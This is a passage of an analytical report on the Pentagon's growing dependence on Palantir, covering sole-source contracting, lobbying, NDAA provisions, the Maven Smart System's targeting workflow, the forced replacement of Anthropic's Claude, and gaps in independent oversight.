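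Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticised the lack of a stated legal ground, noting that a contracting officer must certify that the written justification for any exception is accurate. According to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*, Williams accepted that Feinberg might only have been asking subordinates for ideas. He thought the omission suggested that officials either did not know about the requirement or saw no need to restate it.

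The Pentagon official who called such memos standard practice linked this one to Business Operators for National Defense, a programme launched in February that places private-sector executives in military purchasing. The Pentagon could support the claim that such memos are standard by publishing a few of the others, but it has not.

The memo doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, because a contracting officer could still write a proper justification. But that officer would be in an awkward position, deciding whether a competition is possible after the department's second-highest official had already chosen the supplier.

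### How concentrated the spending is

Palantir's US government revenue reached $953 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 96% from $486 million a year earlier, according to *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The figure includes sales to civilian agencies as well as the military.

About half of Palantir's federal obligations since 2024 came through contracts awarded without competition. Defense One reported that such contracts made up 14.8% of awards across the government in the first half of 2026, up from 12.6% a year earlier. Palantir's share is more than three times as high, but the comparison is rough because the Palantir figure counts dollars over more than two years, while the federal one counts awards over six months. Some of Palantir's uncontested work also continues contracts it first won against competitors.

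Palantir won 40% of the unclassified money that the Pentagon spent in fiscal 2025 through commercial solutions openings, which are simplified competitions meant to attract new suppliers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). That share was only $27 million, which puts the whole market at less than $70 million, and a single $19.6 million award made up most of Palantir's total.

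Palantir's defenders can point to its private customers. Its US commercial revenue grew 148% in the same quarter, to $984 million, and overtook its US government revenue for the first time. Companies don't need a sole-source justification to buy Palantir's software, and many are buying it. This is good evidence that the product attracts new customers, but weaker evidence about whether the Army, after seven years on Vantage, is paying a fair price.

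### Hiring and lobbying

Some critics think influence in Washington has also helped Palantir. In February 2025 the Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir’s Expanding Influence Operation* traced people who had moved between the company and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which buys and oversees data and AI systems. Greg Little, one of the first officials to run the office, joined Palantir in 2023. David Spirk, a former Pentagon chief data officer who had helped create the office, joined a year earlier. Others moved from Palantir to the office.

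The group also found that Palantir's annual lobbying spending rose from a little over $1 million in 2016 to almost $5.8 million in 2024. In the last quarter of 2023, the company spent more on lobbying than Northrop Grumman, a much older defence contractor. Palantir did not respond to the group's request for comment. Another campaign group, the Revolving Door Project, reported that Palantir spent more than $3.3 million on outside lobbying firms and $6 million on in-house lobbyists in 2025. The two sums may overlap, because companies often include outside fees in their own totals.

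Palantir is not alone in this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that nine AI companies had raised their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, still much less than the five largest contractors spent.

None of these findings shows that a former official or a lobbyist changed a particular award. The hiring may matter more for lock-in than for corruption. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, says that Palantir, unlike traditional contractors, tends to recruit from the middle ranks. According to the news site The Nerve, she describes a strategy of targeting people who have used the software and know the customer's culture. The government would need such people to plan a move to another system.

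Officials' financial interests in Palantir add to the suspicion. The Next Web cited ProPublica data showing that at least 100 administration officials had some investment in the company and that President Trump had reported a holding of at least $1 million. Feinberg's disclosures did not list Palantir.

### What Congress has done

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, deals with parts of the problem. Its most relevant military provision, section 1504, creates a working group to govern data ontologies across the department and make data easier to share, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The group could lower the cost of switching suppliers if the Pentagon agreed its own definitions of a "vehicle" or a "ready" unit and programmes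 adopted them, because a new supplier would not have to reconstruct those definitions from Palantir's settings.

Section 6602 addresses dependence more directly, but only for intelligence agencies. It requires them to develop model contract terms that cover technical data rights, reduce reliance on proprietary information and favour software that works with other systems. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025) welcomed this as a way to strengthen the government's bargaining position, but noted that agencies do not have to use the terms.

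Other sections push the Pentagon towards companies like Palantir. According to War on the Rocks, Section 1822 requires senior officials to document their reasons before choosing a non-commercial product. This strengthens the preference for commercial products that Palantir relied on in court. Toh criticised two further changes. One raised from $2 million to $10 million the contract value above which companies must certify their cost and pricing data, and the other exempted "nontraditional" contractors from the requirement. He argued that this information matters most when the Pentagon depends on a single supplier. The changes probably make little difference to Palantir, because the rules already exempted commercial products.

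In *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expected that the Pentagon might ask to buy broader data rights even for commercial products. The final act left out a "right to repair", which would help the military maintain equipment without depending on the manufacturer. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee added right-to-repair language to its 2027 bill with support from both parties (Breaking Defense, 2026). Even if that language becomes law, it may do little to help a buyer leave a commercial data platform.

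The committee's bill would also set up a faster process for approving and deploying AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms, according to MeriTalk. This could make it easier to replace a model that runs on a platform like Palantir's, but not the platform itself.

Neither GAO nor the Pentagon's inspector general appears to have published an audit of the Army agreement. The Army's first review should fall between January and July 2027. The Army has not promised to publish the results or to estimate what leaving would cost.

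## The Maven Smart System, dependence in war and oversight

The Army uses Vantage mainly for internal management, but commanders use the Maven Smart System to find and strike targets, so changing its supplier could disrupt military operations.

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a plan to have AI analyse drone video, because military drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. The team sent its first models that year to special operators in Somalia, who found the software useless and disconnected it. It later became more helpful, but more than half of its detections were still wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project.

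Google supplied some of the algorithms until 2019, when its contract ended after employee protests. Toh and Mullins write that Palantir quickly took over that contract, but Manson writes that another company maintained Google's algorithms at first, until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Manson traces Palantir's role to a separate effort, begun in 2018, to build one platform for showing video, data and detections together. Palantir's prototype largely beat the alternatives and became the Maven Smart System.

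Project Maven lost two algorithm suppliers in about a year but continued. This was probably easier because early users viewed the detections in whatever software they already had and had not yet built their work around a single platform.

### From sensor feed to strike order

CSIS pieced together how the system works from Pentagon demonstrations, Manson's reporting and unpublished Palantir documents. A strike can go through five steps:

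1. Maven puts drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one map, together with the positions of friendly forces and civilians.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the model's label and confirms or corrects it.
4. A user selects a target. An algorithm then proposes aircraft or other weapons and ranks them, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike.
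5. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds.

People decide whether a detection is correct, which weapon to use and whether to strike, but they can do so with very little thought. One officer told Manson about quickly and repeatedly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who expanded the use of Maven to help Ukraine in 2022, expects all of this to be automated eventually.

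Large language models let users query the data in plain English. They can also suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Other tools let users build their own AI assistants without writing code, so each headquarters would have more to rebuild if the Pentagon left Palantir.

### From a pilot to a permanent budget line

In May 2023 the Pentagon published its justification for buying $13 million of Maven software from Palantir without competition. It called the company the only suitable supplier, according to Poulson (2023, *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*). In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. It was meant to serve thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir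 wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion. DefenseScoop's *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* quoted an Army official who said that having the contract ready would make it quicker to get licences, but that "no acquisition decisions have been made".

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had over 100,000, a rise that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, linked to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October the Marine Corps extended its licences to allow accounts for authorised personnel at every level of the commands covered.

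In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, an approved acquisition program with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. He wanted Maven to have stable funding and to be at the centre of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services.

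The Pentagon then asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to expand access to Maven. That one-year request exceeds the entire ceiling of the 2024 contract. CSIS's figure of $2.3 billion also covers the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management system, so the two sums probably overlap.

A program of record is hard to cancel. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Virginia Burger of the Project On Government Oversight called the status "as permanent a position as a program can get". A former senior defence official thought that if Palantir made Maven the main command platform for all the services, it would "lock them in for a decade".

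Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, saw a practical reason for the change, because the services tend not to organise training and maintenance for a system until it has this status. But she thought Maven had grown so quickly because it had little structure, and worried that formal status might stifle it.

### BAE Systems' protest

Washington Technology reported that BAE Systems' 2025 protest against the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) concerned Palantir's GARNET platform. The protest was not about Maven, which NGA helped run at the time, but it is relevant here because it involved a law that allows a prototype to become a long contract.

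NGA first justified the award under 10 U.S.C. 3204(a)(1), which allows a sole-source contract when no other supplier can meet the need. After BAE objected, NGA switched to 10 U.S.C. 4022(f), which did not require it to show that Palantir was the only possible supplier. This provision lets a defence agency award a production contract without a new competition to a company that developed the prototype under an "other transaction" agreement, provided that the agency held a competition for the original agreement.

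An expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that other transactions are "the perfect way to facilitate sweetheart deals". That seems too strong for an agreement that companies had to compete for. Bidders who expect a production contract also have a reason to offer a good price at the start. But the agency has to choose early, when it knows least about the finished product. The production contract here could last five years, though NGA agreed to review its scope and length to encourage competition later.

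### What the performance figures measure

The 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes without saying who made it, the exercises showed that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

Some of the difference may come from two decades of progress in communications and computing. The comparison also seems to leave out the engineers and contractors who keep Maven running. An exercise cannot fully reproduce the confusion of war or an enemy's attempts to deceive the sensors.

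CSIS also reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had previously been possible. It does not say who counted the targets or how anyone calculated the earlier limit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day's total was about three times that average, perhaps because planners had prepared many targets in advance. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range.

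Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, claims a far larger gain. He said planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the work has fallen from 4,000 person-hours to four. An anonymous NGA official gave Manson a more modest estimate, saying computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Palantir and the NGA both had a stake in Maven's success, and neither estimate comes with a published method.

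Maven probably saves a lot of time, which helps explain why commanders want it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems.

But these figures don't show how often the models mislabel an object, how often analysts catch the error or how many civilians die. A count of targets would not distinguish the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, from a strike on a missile launcher, whatever part software played in hitting the school. Faster targeting could save civilians by helping analysts notice them, or kill more of them by making more strikes possible.

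### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's 2026 order that contractors stop using Anthropic's Claude tested Palantir's claim that its software is open to any AI model. The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, according to Mathews (2026). On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and allowed six months for the switch away from Claude. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

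In February, an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

A month later, users and contractors described the early effects in a Reuters report published by Air Force Times (2026). Some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others were delaying the change because they still used Claude to create automated workflows, and developers were frustrated that they might lose AI agents they had built. Maven used prompts and workflows that engineers had created with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, who runs a government security contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

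Sankar said in October that replacing Claude had not affected operations. He added that the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models with downloadable weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Users chose among them, according to Stan.

Both accounts may be true, because the users were describing the start of the process and Sankar was describing its result seven months later. Toh and Mullins wrote after Sankar's interview that the military was reportedly still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the reports they linked to dated from March, so they do not contradict him. If he is right, the change took much less time than Saunders had predicted.

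The claim of "no operational impact" is incomplete. Sankar did not say what the work cost, who paid for it or how many workflows users had to rebuild. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a comparison of the old and new models. Maven was also less open in practice before 2026 than Palantir's claim suggested, because Claude powered all of its language features. Other models could connect to the platform in principle, but they first needed approval for classified networks.

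### Why replacing the platform would be harder

A language model has a fairly narrow connection to Maven. The platform sends it text and a list of actions it may take, and the model returns an answer or a request to take one of them. Engineers can give two models the same tasks and compare the results. Replacing Palantir, however, would mean moving everything the models rely on, from data connections to applications.

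Palantir knew the system and also had good reason to help remove Claude, because it would have lost business if Maven had stopped working. By contrast, if the Pentagon replaced Palantir, the company that knew the system best would be losing the contract.

Easy switching between models may even make the Pentagon more dependent on Palantir, because model suppliers compete with one another while the platform that connects them stays in place. Sankar said the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has promised the Pentagon will never again depend on a single model, but his promise does not cover the platform.

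A better test would be to run one headquarters' data and workflows on a rival platform and measure the cost. The Army has at least shown that Palantir can lose the central role in a new system. In June 2026 it chose Anduril's Lattice software as the data layer for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, vehicles and commanders in the field. Palantir remained a partner (DefenseScoop, 2026). In October the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to expand NGC2 (Lawrence, 2026).

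The Army's choice of Anduril is good evidence that Palantir has a serious rival. But the software was for a new system, so the choice doesn't show what it would cost to remove Palantir from an established one. The Army could also become locked in to Anduril.

### Who can inspect and control the system

Toh and Mullins trace the military's limited control over the AI it rents to decades of outsourcing, which reduced the government's ability to build and maintain its own technology. They would let the government keep buying commercial products, but they want it to rebuild enough expertise to develop and oversee key parts of its AI systems, especially the data. They accept that this would cost more at first.

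Palantir's Sankar says that AI does not pick the targets and that people still run the targeting process. This answers the charge that machines decide alone, but an officer who approves a detection may have no way of knowing how often the model is wrong. Outsiders may need access to the models and their test results to find out.

The Pentagon's poor record of connecting its own systems also supports buying a product that works. Six years into the CJADC2 effort, the services were pursuing projects "largely in isolation and without clear goals", according to GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025). GAO warned that the work would probably be slower and less efficient as a result, and might produce nothing. Maven reached 100,000 users in the meantime.

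GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress, share lessons between projects and deal with the main obstacles. It did not recommend relying on one supplier. The Pentagon agreed with two of the recommendations and partly with the third. It would also need such measures of progress to judge Maven.

Michael objected to Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, saying during the dispute that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". This gave critics another argument, because his reasoning applies to any supplier that the Pentagon cannot quickly replace, even one that agrees with its policies today.

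Sources also disagree about who owns Maven. Toh and Mullins say that Palantir does, but *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps called it "government-owned, contractor-operated" in an October announcement. The same announcement described Maven as commercial software containing data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department. The most likely explanation is that the government owns the data and interfaces and Palantir owns the underlying software. Owning the interfaces would make it easier for the government to connect a replacement, but would not give it a right to inspect Palantir's code.

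Secrecy makes outside oversight harder. Kraus notes that for years the Pentagon has exempted Project Maven from journalists' freedom of information requests and classified its budget, although some of the planned spending now appears in public budget requests. When DefenseScoop asked how the 2026 transfer of Maven from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office would work, an official declined to answer, citing operational security. The former senior defence official found this reason unconvincing because the department regularly posted videos of its strikes.

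### An Army warning about another system

The clearest public example of an internal security review is the Army's 2025 review of the NGC2 prototype, which Anduril was building with Palantir, Microsoft and other partners under a $100 million contract. On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology chief responsible for the prototype's security approval, warned colleagues to treat it as "very high risk".

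Chiulli found that any authorised user could open all the applications and data, regardless of clearance, and that the system kept no log of their activity. It also hosted outside applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that needed assessment. "We cannot verify that the software itself is secure," Chiulli wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

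Anduril called the findings an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with them. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That is consistent with the published details about outside applications, but it does not establish who was responsible for the weak access controls. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the review had helped the Army and the supplier identify and reduce the risks (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

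By August 2026 the Army was scanning every application's code and reviewing its risks before letting it into NGC2. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the system's defences during tests. In one recent test, monitoring tools automatically isolated an application behaving strangely. Some soldiers still lost access to parts of the system because of poor connections, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

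These fixes address several of Chiulli's main complaints, but the evidence for them comes from the officers and officials running or supporting the programme. The episode shows that the government can find serious faults in a contractor's system when it has the access and staff to look. It provides little evidence about Maven's security, because Maven is a separate system that the published findings did not cover.

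In December 2025 lawmakers were considering withholding half of NGC2's funding until they had enough proof that it worked, according to The Washington Times (2025). GAO later examined the programme's schedule and cost estimates. The Army replied that the scheduling problem GAO had raised was no longer an obstacle, but that the cost estimate was still being validated, DefenseScoop reported. The Army was asking for nearly $4 billion at the time.

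There appears to be no published independent test of Maven and no congressional inquiry devoted to it. The closest work by the DoD Inspector General, *Evaluation of a Line of Effort* (2025), examined how the CJADC2 effort shares information with allies. Probasco thinks Maven is reaching the point where Congress would want more oversight.

The Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation, which checks whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions, would be a natural choice to test Maven's accuracy independently. According to Defense Daily, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Hegseth to justify his steep cuts to that office and his decision to classify weapons reports that used to be public.
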